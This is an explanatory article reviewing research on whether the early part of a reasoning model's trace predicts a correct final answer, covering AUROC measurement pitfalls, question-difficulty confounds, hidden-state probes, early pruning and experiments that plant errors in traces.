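# Does the Start of a Reasoning Trace Predict the Final Answer?

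## What does it mean to predict an answer from the start of a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025, brought the method into wide use, and researchers soon asked how early in the trace one can tell whether the answer will be right. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported a strong signal after only four tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), or about three English words. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, countered that such high scores can come from the difficulty of the questions alone. Part of the disagreement is about data, but a good part is about what "predict" means.

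### From question to answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. The new token joins the text and the step repeats. For a question x and a text of T tokens, the probability of the whole text is therefore a product:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

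Every factor has all the earlier tokens in its condition. A wrong number in the second line is part of the input for every line after it, which is the basic reason to suspect that openings matter. Because the draw is random, the same model can write two different traces for the same question and reach two different answers. Each trace with its answer is one attempt. (A researcher can also make the model take the likeliest token every time, as David did, and then each question yields a single attempt.)

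A reasoning model generates its trace by the same mechanism as any other text, but its training is different. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a model a template that asks for reasoning between two markers and an answer after them. The training rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the traces grew longer and the model began to correct itself. In one printed example, it squares both sides of an equation, writes "Wait, wait" and starts over. Earlier models rarely corrected themselves. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that solutions that go wrong soon become unrecoverable. If reasoning models do recover, a bad opening should be a weaker sign of a bad answer than it was in 2021.

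### Where the opening ends

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. An invented trace, much shorter than a real one, might run as follows, with three possible cuts marked:

> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 100 / 4 = 25 multiples of 4. **(A)** Since 100 / 6 is between 16 and 17, there are 16 multiples of 6. That makes 41, but some **(B)** numbers are on both lists. Those are the multiples of 4 × 6 = 24, and there are 4 of them, so 41 − 4 = 37. **(C)** Alternatively, I can list the overlap directly, starting with 12, 24, 36. But 12 is on both lists and is not a multiple of 24. So the overlap is the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them, which gives 41 − 8 = 33.

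The model then gives its answer, 33, which is correct. The text before a cut is a prefix.

Cut A comes after a fixed count of about 30 tokens. In real studies, the count ranges from four tokens, in David's work, to 2,048, where *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods. With a fixed count, the experimenter knows beforehand how much compute is needed.

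Cut B falls at 40% of the trace's length. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut every trace into tenths by length so that they could compare long and short traces at the same stage. This method suits the study of finished traces, but a running system cannot use it to decide when to stop, because the length of a trace is unknown until it ends.

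Cut C comes just before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* after finding "Wait" too frequent and ambiguous and "Let me verify" too rare. In a test set they built from these openings, the length ranged from 344 to 3,928 tokens. The word may also appear very late or never, and for their experiments on saving computation they switched to a fixed 512 tokens.

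Where the trace is cut can reverse the prediction. The invented trace contains no mistakes up to A or B. At C it has just reached a wrong total, so anyone judging the attempt there would expect it to fail, even though it reaches the correct answer a few lines later.

### What counts as a good attempt

"Quality" in these studies nearly always means that the final answer matches the answer key. A program can check that for thousands of attempts, but it is a narrow standard. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, and a blind guess on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. Sound work with a slip in the last line counts as a failure. The standard also ignores whether the trace is clear and whether it faithfully reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

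A model's pass rate on a question is the share of its attempts that end in the right answer, so 48 right out of 64 is a pass rate of 75%. Majority voting, which samples many attempts and returns the most common answer, is often used to do better than a single attempt. It helps when the wrong attempts give many different answers, so that the right answer is the most common. In *DeepSeek-R1*, voting raised a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 77.9% to 86.7%.

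Voting uses many tokens, and early prediction could reduce that number. With 64 attempts per question, Liao and colleagues had a small model write about 781,000 tokens for each competition problem, or about 12,000 per attempt. A 512-token opening is about 4% of one attempt. If openings showed which attempts were going wrong, a system could drop those attempts early, a practice known as early pruning, and use the tokens elsewhere. A good score based on the opening could also help to choose among finished attempts that disagree. Early prediction matters for evaluation too, because a model whose results depend on its first few lines is poor at correcting itself, and a count of right answers would not reveal that.

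Most of the evidence comes from four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic.
- MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty tags from 1 to 5.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 questions for three hours, and according to its organiser, MAA, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its two sittings a year make a set of 30.
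- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both expert validators answered them correctly and most non-experts missed them, by the description in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026).

The best current models score close to the maximum on these sets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three models at 97% to 99% on AIME 2026 and eight at 87% to 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond. A model that is almost always right makes few wrong attempts to predict. The prefix studies mostly use smaller open models, which still fail often enough to study and whose internal states researchers can inspect. Their results may therefore not carry over to the largest systems.

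### Ways to read a prefix

The most direct method is forced answering, in which the experimenter ends the trace at the cut and makes the model answer immediately. On multiple-choice questions, Ballon and colleagues had the model write a single token and recorded the probability of each option's letter, which shows both the model's answer and how strongly it favors that answer. At cut C in the invented trace, a forced answer would most likely be 37.

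Continuations can give a different verdict on the same prefix. Here the experimenter leaves the trace open, samples new text from the cut several times, and counts how often the answer comes out right. From cut C many continuations might find the mistake. The count estimates the chance of success given the question and the prefix:

V(prefix) = P(right answer | question, prefix) ≈ right continuations / all continuations

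Forced answering thus measures what the model can already answer, while continuations measure which answer the attempt is likely to reach. The continuation estimate is noisy when there are few samples. Bulut took four continuations at each cut and pointed out that a prefix with a true success rate of 50% will still yield at least three correct answers out of four 31% of the time. Bi and colleagues took 32 per prefix. Sampling that many takes so much compute that continuations are mainly useful for measuring prefixes in research or supplying training labels for a method that needs less compute.

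One method that takes less compute is to score the text alone. Liao and colleagues ran a process reward model, a separate model trained to grade the steps of a solution, over each opening and used its grade for the last step as the grade for the whole opening. Before reasoning models existed, Cobbe and colleagues had trained a verifier to estimate, after every token, the probability that a solution would turn out correct. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, scored text without grading the mathematics. They sorted stretches of text into seven kinds of move by their opening words, such as "wait, let me" or "so the answer", and predicted correctness from the pattern of moves.

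The last approach looks inside the model. At every token the model computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from them, in this case whether the answer will be right. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are weights fitted to attempts with known outcomes, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. David pooled the hidden states of the last four tokens before the cut, compressed them to at most 128 numbers and fitted a probe of this type. A still simpler internal signal needs no training: Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how far the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates. None of these signals draws on a private store of information about the attempt.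 The model computes its hidden states from the question and the text so far, so a probe can at best bring out what those two already determine.

### How good is a prediction?

The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

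AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ is the score of the correct attempt and S₋ that of the incorrect one. Take five attempts whose openings received these scores:

| Attempt | Score of the opening | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right |
| 2 | 0.7 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.6 | right |
| 4 | 0.4 | right |
| 5 | 0.2 | wrong |

Pairing each of the three right attempts with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. Attempt 1 outscores both wrong attempts, while attempts 3 and 4 each outscore only attempt 5. The right attempt scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

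AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An AUROC of 0.67 does not mean that 67% of the verdicts are correct, or that an opening with a score of 0.9 succeeds nine times in ten. Even with a perfect ranking, a vote weighted by score may choose the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues describe five attempts, four of which share the same wrong answer. If the correct attempt scores 2 and the others score 1 each, the AUROC is 1, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

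AUROC also depends on which attempts are paired. Pooled AUROC mixes attempts at many questions, while within-question AUROC compares only attempts at the same question, so it needs questions with both right and wrong attempts. These can be scarce. When Liao and colleagues excluded the questions that a 7-billion-parameter model always got right or always got wrong in 64 attempts, 38 of 60 remained.

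### Three meanings of "predicts"

A claim that an opening predicts the answer may only reflect that the model tends to get questions like this one right, which can be predicted without a trace. Bulut built such a predictor from the problem's difficulty label, its topic, the model's identity and a few counts, such as the number of characters and equation tokens, all known before the model generates its first token. This kind of predictor helps in deciding how many attempts to run, but it cannot choose between two attempts at the same question. Both get the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC can still be high, and *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that predictors that work across questions pick up much question-level information.

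A stronger claim is about the attempt. Among attempts at the same question, those with one kind of opening reach the correct answer more often than those with another. In the counting problem above, for example, attempts that take the overlap to be the multiples of 24 might reach 33 less often than the rest. Early pruning relies on such a difference whenever it picks among attempts at a single question.

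The causal claim is that a different opening would have led to a different result, and testing it requires an intervention. Liao and colleagues took working that led to a correct answer, changed the numerical answer in it by 1 or 10, and let the model continue from there. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that had no prefix, using the same total number of tokens for each. Otherwise, an opening may seem valuable merely because the remaining work is short enough to fit the token limit.

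Evidence about attempts partly supports the causal claim. For a given question, the model continues from only the text so far, so if continuations from one prefix succeed more often than continuations from another, the difference must come from the prefixes. This does not show which part of the prefix is responsible. Attempts that contain "4 × 6 = 24" may also be hasty in other ways, and they might still fail if that line were corrected.

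## Does an early score track the attempt, or only how hard the question is?

Zhou and colleagues use an example to show how misleading a pooled AUROC can be. A model gets an easy question right in nine of ten attempts and a hard question right in one of ten. A scoring rule gives every attempt at the easy question a 1 and every attempt at the hard question a 0, regardless of its trace. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though right and wrong attempts at the same question get the same score.

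The two questions together have ten right attempts and ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt:

| Right attempt at | Wrong attempt at | Pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | won: the right attempt scores higher |
| hard question | easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | lost: the wrong attempt scores higher |
| easy question | easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied |
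| hard question | hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied |

With ties counting half, the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The 18 pairs that compare attempts at the same question are all ties, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

### Two kinds of pairs

The same count works for any score. Let N_same be the number of right-wrong pairs from the same question and N_diff the number from different questions. Let A_same and A_diff be the shares of those pairs that the right attempt wins, again with ties as half. The pooled AUROC is all the wins divided by all the pairs:

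AUROC_pooled = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff) = λ × A_same + (1 − λ) × A_diff

Here λ is the fraction of pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, A_same is 0.5, and A_diff is 81/82 (about 0.988), which again gives 0.90.

With more questions, λ becomes much smaller. Take Q questions with k attempts each, and let p be the pass rate of a question and p̄ the average pass rate. Each question supplies k² × p(1 − p) same-question pairs, while the whole set has k²Q² × p̄(1 − p̄) pairs of either kind. The k² cancels:

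λ = (1/Q) × [average of p(1 − p)] / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The average of p(1 − p) is never larger than p̄(1 − p̄), so λ is at most 1/Q. This limit is 3.3% for a set of 30 AIME questions and 0.5% for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Sampling hundreds of attempts per question does not raise it. With only one attempt per question, as in David's experiment, there are no same-question pairs, so λ is zero. Bulut concludes that a pooled AUROC from such a design cannot by itself show that a probe has learned anything about the attempt.

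A high A_diff is consistent with a score that tracks the attempt and with one that tracks only the question's difficulty. A score that detected real mistakes would also rank many different-question pairs correctly, because it would place a flawed attempt at one question below a sound attempt at another.

A classifier that predicts correctness on new questions may still be tracking only how hard each question is. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted correctness from the path of the hidden states through the first 20% of a response. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.88 for three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and no question appeared in both the training and the test data. That split stops the classifier from memorizing which questions the model fails, but the classifier could still learn what hard questions look like in general and recognize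 new ones. The experiment had three responses to each of 86 questions, and most questions had only right or only wrong responses, so it provided little evidence about whether the classifier can distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

### How far difficulty alone can go

To see how high question difficulty can push a pooled AUROC in real data, Bulut scored each attempt by the pass rate of the other attempts at the same question. This score uses neither the trace nor the wording of the question. Its AUROC was 0.873 on 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 generations covering 91,573 mathematics problems. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 1 if that attempt had succeeded and 0 if it had failed. By Bulut's count, papers on hidden-state probes report AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95.

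The result also holds outside mathematics. On 64 GPQA-Diamond questions, each with 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of score reached 0.917, even though lucky guesses on four-option questions make outcomes harder to predict. It reached 0.981 on 128 MATH problems, where each attempt could be scored using 255 others.

These figures slightly understate the case. In the example with two questions, a right attempt at the easy question has eight successes among the other nine attempts, while the wrong attempt has nine, so the wrong attempt gets the higher score. The same happens at the hard question, so the 18 ties become losses and the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81. Over thousands of questions the drop is negligible, because very few pairs come from the same question.

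Bulut's score shows that an AUROC of 0.87, quoted alone, is not evidence that the start of a trace carries any information about that particular trace. It does not prove that the published probes detect only difficulty. It also can't replace a probe in practice, because it needs finished attempts and an answer key, and a running system has neither for a new question.

### What is left within a question

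Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of pairs directly. They sampled many responses from five reasoning models on two AIME sets and GPQA-Diamond, and scored each response in four ways based on how certain the model was about its tokens. One score, the logit gap, is the log-probability of the most likely candidate at each token minus that of the 20th most likely, averaged over the response. A large gap means the model strongly favored a few candidates.

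For whole traces, the right attempt had a larger gap than the wrong one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the different-question figure, because different-question pairs made up 99.05% of all pairs on average. For Gemma 4-26B, the pooled AUROC was 0.763 even though the same-question figure was 0.498, no better than chance. Certainty scores separated right from wrong attempts better in different-question pairs than in same-question pairs for all 60 combinations of model, question set and score.

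The first 1,000 tokens alone did worse. The logit gap's average within-question AUROC was 0.500, and no model averaged above 0.514. The same tokens were informative about difficulty. When two questions had different pass rates, the one with the higher pass rate also had the larger average gap 72.3% of the time. Averaging over many attempts at a question favors this comparison because it removes much of the noise in a single attempt, but noise does not explain why the within-question AUROC is exactly at chance. The share of question pairs ordered correctly rose from 57.8% with the first 100 tokens to 69.1% with 500, and increased little after 1,000.

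The two measures use different questions. The within-question comparison leaves out questions that a model always or never solves, which are the easiest to tell apart by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this matters for whole traces by limiting both measures to questions the model solves only some of the time. The difficulty figure for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, compared with 0.615 within questions, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. So part of the contrast for whole traces comes from the choice of questions. That choice doesn't explain the null result for openings, which never involved the excluded questions.

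Token certainty is a crude signal, and a trained probe might find more. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* sampled 32 attempts per question from four models and trained a linear probe on the hidden states of four tokens about 15% of the way through each attempt. It then tested the probe on new questions, both across questions and within them. Each cell below gives the AUROC across questions, then the AUROC within questions. The last column covers a set of small logic puzzles from the Big-Bench Hard benchmark.

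| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| Average | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.52 |

Eleven of the twelve results drop by 0.13 or more. The exception is the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, which stayed close to 0.63. The same model fell to 0.51 on the other two sets, so the exception may be specific to this model on GSM8K rather than a sign that the openings of reasoning models are more predictive in general.

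The study also compared a similar probe, a small neural network, with forced answering on GSM8K. At the very start of a trace, the probe already predicted the outcome well across questions, while forced answers were almost never right. The probe's accuracy then declined before rising again toward the end. The researchers tentatively attribute the early peak and decline to information about the question that fades as the model moves away from the prompt. This explanation fits better than a signal about the attempt, which should grow as the attempt proceeds.

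The probe in the table could have missed a real signal about attempts, because it was trained on many different questions, where the easiest way to reduce errors is to learn difficulty. A probe trained on pairs of attempts at the same question might find that signal. When the researchers trained scorers on such pairs, the within-question AUROC improved to between 0.61 and 0.94, but those scorers used hidden states from the last phase of the reasoning, where the answer is often already evident. Bulut's re-test of a hidden-state probe on the first few hundred tokens included a version trained to ignore differences between questions, and the average signal it found was small.

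### Separating the attempt from the question

To test whether an early score reflects more than the question's difficulty, a researcher can build a predictor from the question alone and measure how much the early score improves on it. A researcher can also sample many attempts at each question and compare only attempts at the same question.

A baseline that uses only the question takes little compute and works even with one attempt per question. In a test whose rules Bulut fixed in advance, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including the model's uncertainty and the movement of its hidden states, raised the AUROC to 0.85. With only 33 attempts in the test set, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test did not show a clear gain but could not rule out a useful one.

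The weakness of this remedy is that any difficulty the baseline misses will appear as a gain from the trace. A 1-to-5 difficulty label and a few counts describe how hard a problem is for people better than they describe how hard it is for a particular model. A stricter baseline would use the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it has written anything.

Comparing attempts at the same question avoids the need to measure difficulty, but it requires many more samples, and there may be few questions that a strong model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

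The two remedies can also seem to disagree. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied both to a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers several times for each token. The model answered 1,164 synthetic logic questions, four times each. A probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer by then. The hidden states raised the pooled AUROC by 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval that just included zero. Adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the baseline left the gain about the same, at 0.049.

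In 73 held-out pairs of attempts at the same question, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. This is compatible with the pooled AUROC figures above, which alone might suggest that the probe detected mostly difficulty. Same-question pairs carry so little weight in a pooled AUROC that a real signal within questions hardly changes it.

Kirin's result is the best evidence here that an opening can carry information about the attempt, but it is narrow. On GSM8K, the same kind of probe ranked only 53% of same-question pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing. A second version of the model gave 57% on the logic questions, which is also too close to chance to distinguish from guessing.

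On the logic task, the probe may have been detecting how early the answer appeared. In 78% of the same-question pairs, the answer appeared sooner in the wrong attempt than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Comparing attempts at the same question therefore controls for difficulty but not for other differences between attempts, most obviously length.

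*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) uses trace length as a baseline, since shorter traces are known to be right more often (the opposite of the pattern on Kirin's task). To correct for length, the researchers first subtract each question's averages from the score and the logarithm of the trace length. They then fit one line that predicts the adjusted score from the adjusted length, and compute the AUROC of the part of the score that the line does not explain. They also exclude traces that hit the token limit, since these count as wrong and would be trivial to spot.

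Even when every prefix is cut at 512 tokens, a score may still pick up signs of how long the full attempt will run. A system that drops attempts early can use any sign of failure, including a sign that the model will keep generating text until it reaches the token limit. But anyone claiming that the score measures the quality of the reasoning needs to correct for length.

If each question has only one attempt, a rougher alternative to comparing attempts at the same question is to compare attempts at different questions with the same difficulty score. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this and finds that a method that estimates confidence from the record of earlier attempts still has an AUROC 0.05 higher than the model's own stated confidence. However, two questions with the same score may not be equally hard for the model, so the score may not fully control for difficulty.

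### What a difficulty signal is good for

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score can easily do well on the usual measures without separating attempts at the same question. In its version of the easy-and-hard example, a model states a confidence of 0.95 on questions it gets right 95% of the time and 0.05 on questions it gets right 5% of the time. These scores are perfectly calibrated because they match the model's accuracy. But every attempt at a given question gets the same score, so weighting a vote among the attempts by confidence doesn't change the result.

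They found a milder version of this in practice. They computed four kinds of confidence score on finished answers from nine models, and used each kind to weight the votes of ten attempts. The best-calibrated score, which came from asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, ranked only 52.2% of same-question pairs correctly and reduced the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy by 10%. Using the probability the model gave to "1" in the same kind of rating ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and reduced the number of attempts by 46%. Across all four methods, those that ranked more same-question pairs correctly also saved more attempts.

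An early score that tracks only difficulty can still help a system decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, whether to warn the user that the answer is unreliable, and how many attempts to make. Zhou and colleagues built a method for the last decision. It samples attempts until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a set threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256. Easy questions tend to produce confident openings and reach 32 quickly, so the method can give hard questions more attempts even if the openings don't show which attempts are right.

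The method used 82.4% fewer tokens than making 256 attempts at every question, and the accuracy of majority voting fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Weighting the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens of each attempt raised accuracy to 79.54%. This is consistent with the earlier measurements, in which the signal about difficulty came early and the weaker signal about the attempt came late.

The saving alone is weak evidence that the early score is good. The method used 43.5 attempts per question on average, and a flat rule of 44 attempts per question would save about as many tokens without looking at any opening. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* includes a flat rule as a comparison for this reason. Better evidence for the early score is that, for all five models, the method used more attempts on the hardest group of questions than on the easiest.

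## Does a bad opening cause a wrong answer?

The direct way to test whether an opening causes a wrong answer is to compare continuations from it with fresh attempts at the same question.

Luo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, ran this test on three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model first answered every AIME 2024 question 32 times. The researchers then picked ten wrong attempts per model, each at a different question that the model had also answered correctly at least once. They kept the first 15% of each attempt and sampled 16 continuations from it. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 points for every model.

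The 14-billion-parameter model lost 19.88 points (or 7.81 when parallel attempts could share summaries of their work). When the researchers started it from the first 15% of correct attempts instead, it was right 74.38% of the time, so it still failed in about a quarter of cases after a good opening. In a separate experiment, it started from the first 30% of failed attempts and was right only 28.75% of the time. Its usual accuracy on all 30 AIME 2024 questions is 64.47%, but this is only a rough comparison because the experiments used ten selected questions.

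Ten openings per model is a small sample, but larger experiments had similar results. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took four correct and four incorrect attempts per problem from AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, kept the first 15% of each, and sampled eight continuations. The largest drop in accuracy for any model and question set was 27.5 points, with openings from incorrect attempts, and the largest gain was 20.2 points, with openings from correct attempts. They call this the "beginning lock-in effect". It was visible with 15% of the trace and changed little after 35%.

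*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 131 MATH questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. With no prefix, the model's accuracy was 50.3%. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong attempt lowered this to 38.3%, and starting from the first 30% of a correct attempt raised it to 70.3%.

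Openings therefore affect answers, but these models often recovered from bad ones. The size of the drop in accuracy depended on how the researchers chose the openings.

### What choosing failed attempts does to the result

Let p be a model's pass rate on a question and V, as before, the success rate of continuations from a prefix. V varies from prefix to prefix, but its average over all the openings the model writes is p. Attempts with a low V fail more often, so a sample of failed attempts contains more low-V prefixes than usual. Averaging V over the failed and the successful attempts gives:

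average V after a failed attempt's opening = p − Var(V) / (1 − p)

average V after a successful attempt's opening = p + Var(V) / p

Var(V) is the variance of V. In the counting problem from the first section, suppose half of all attempts start by taking the overlap to be the multiples of 24 and succeed 40% of the time. The other half start correctly and succeed 80% of the time, so the overall pass rate is 60%. Continuations from the openings of failed attempts would then succeed 50% of the time, and continuations from the openings of successful attempts would succeed 67% of the time.

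Correct openings and openings with the mistake differ by 40 points, but sorting attempts by outcome shows a gap of only 17. The gap shrinks because a quarter of the failed attempts began correctly and a third of the successful ones began with the mistake. In these experiments, an opening counts as "bad" if it came from a failed attempt, even if the opening contains no error.

The gap between the two averages is Var(V) / (p(1 − p)), which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the prefix has already settled. It is 0 when there is no prefix and 1 when the prefix is the complete trace. Accuracy is therefore bound to fall if the prefix from a failed attempt is long enough, and the informative part is how early this happens. For Kim and colleagues' model the gap was 32 points, so the first 30% of the trace had settled roughly a third of the variation. (The formula is exact for cuts after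 a fixed number of tokens. It is approximate here, because the position of a 30% cut depends on how long the attempt turned out to be.)

An example from Luo and colleagues shows how hard it can be to attribute a wrong answer to a particular mistake. The question concerns rhombi with all four corners on a hyperbola and asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The opening wrongly describes this as a search for the least upper bound. The continuation recovers from this mistake and looks for a lower bound, but then lets a variable go to infinity even though the geometry limits it, and answers 80 instead of 480.

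### First steps and planted errors

Liao and colleagues classified openings by their content rather than by how the attempt ended. They treated the text before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model give an answer at that point. When that answer was wrong, the final answer was 40% less accurate on average. The drop was 43% on questions with a pass rate of up to 33%, and 33% on those with a pass rate above 67%. Across all questions, the correlation between a correct first answer and a correct final answer was 0.60.

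That correlation mixes questions of different difficulty, so it has the same weakness as a pooled AUROC. The breakdown by pass rate helps, although each group still covers a wide range of pass rates. A bigger problem is that a forced answer can be wrong either because the first step contains a mistake or because the work is unfinished. And if the forced answer is right, the model may have solved the whole problem before its first "Alternatively", which makes a correct final answer unsurprising.

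They next changed the opening directly. They took the written solution that follows a correct trace, removed the sentences that announced the final answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version they changed the result by 1 or 10, which lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B from 71.4% to 37.0%.

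This is clear evidence of cause and effect, but the planted text was very different from an ordinary opening. In the printed example, the text correctly works through an entire geometry problem to find m = 100 and n = 13, then wrongly gives m + n as 103. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote only about 1,100 more tokens on average after the planted text, far fewer than a normal attempt at such a problem takes. The experiment shows that the model often accepts a nearly complete solution without checking its last line. It provides little evidence about whether a model can abandon a poor plan after a few hundred tokens.

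Liao and colleagues then built a test from more natural openings, called LaBoR (short for "Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning"). They started with 100 competition questions and had the 7-billion-parameter model write up to eight first steps for each, of which they kept the 667 that ended in "Alternatively". They then filtered these in three stages:

- Forcing an answer after each step and removing the steps that gave the right one left 495.
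- Continuing each remaining step with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and removing it if either model reached the right answer, left 301.
- Keeping one step per question left 53.

This selection strongly favors openings that are hard to recover from, as well as hard questions. Even so, most of the eight models tested lost only 3.7 to 11.4 points when they had to continue from the planted step, compared with seeing the question alone. That is about two to six of the 53 questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing and answered 47.2% correctly.

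Models that were better at solving problems were not always better at recovering from planted steps. Two models that other developers had trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored much higher than the original on the questions alone, but the planted steps lowered their scores by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. These differences amount to only about three questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

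It is also unclear how many of the 53 openings contain a real error. Liao and colleagues annotated two of them. One subtracts two lengths that it should add. The other is about a 2 × 2 grid of squares, and the annotation lists two mistakes in it. The first is the assumption that each square has two shared sides and two unshared ones, but that assumption is true. The second is an awkward choice of method rather than a false statement. An opening like this may precede a wrong answer because the problem is hard and the model has made little progress.

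### Recovery from inserted errors

Models recovered far more often in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The experiments started from correct traces rather than failed attempts, on problems that all nine models could solve. The researchers cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and changed the text there in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, or the start of a trace about an unrelated topic. The original model then continued each changed trace eight times.

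A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right. Most models passed nearly all of the 600 mathematics problems, and the results were similar on 231 science and 326 logic problems. When changes were made 30% of the way through the reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 65.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model passed 94.0%, and QwQ-32B passed 99.3%. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps, with some of the models' own reasoning between the steps.

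QwQ-32B is also one of the three models that lost nearly 20 points in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- The problems were easier for the models. Every model had already solved every problem, whereas Luo and colleagues chose questions on which the model sometimes failed.
- The errors came from outside. A separate model wrote the wrong steps, and the correct work before them stayed in place. When a model makes its own mistake, the misunderstanding behind it may come back when the model checks its work.
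- The measure was lenient. A model that falls from eight correct continuations to five still passes.

The two results are therefore compatible. A capable model can usually recover from a stray error in a problem it knows how to solve, but it recovers less often from its own failed start on a problem near the limit of its ability.

The models used extra tokens to recover. A wrong step lengthened the traces of eight of the nine models by 9% to 32%, and a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened them by at least 53%. The models also expressed doubt more often after an intervention, in sentences such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", but returned to their normal level within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in a correct answer.

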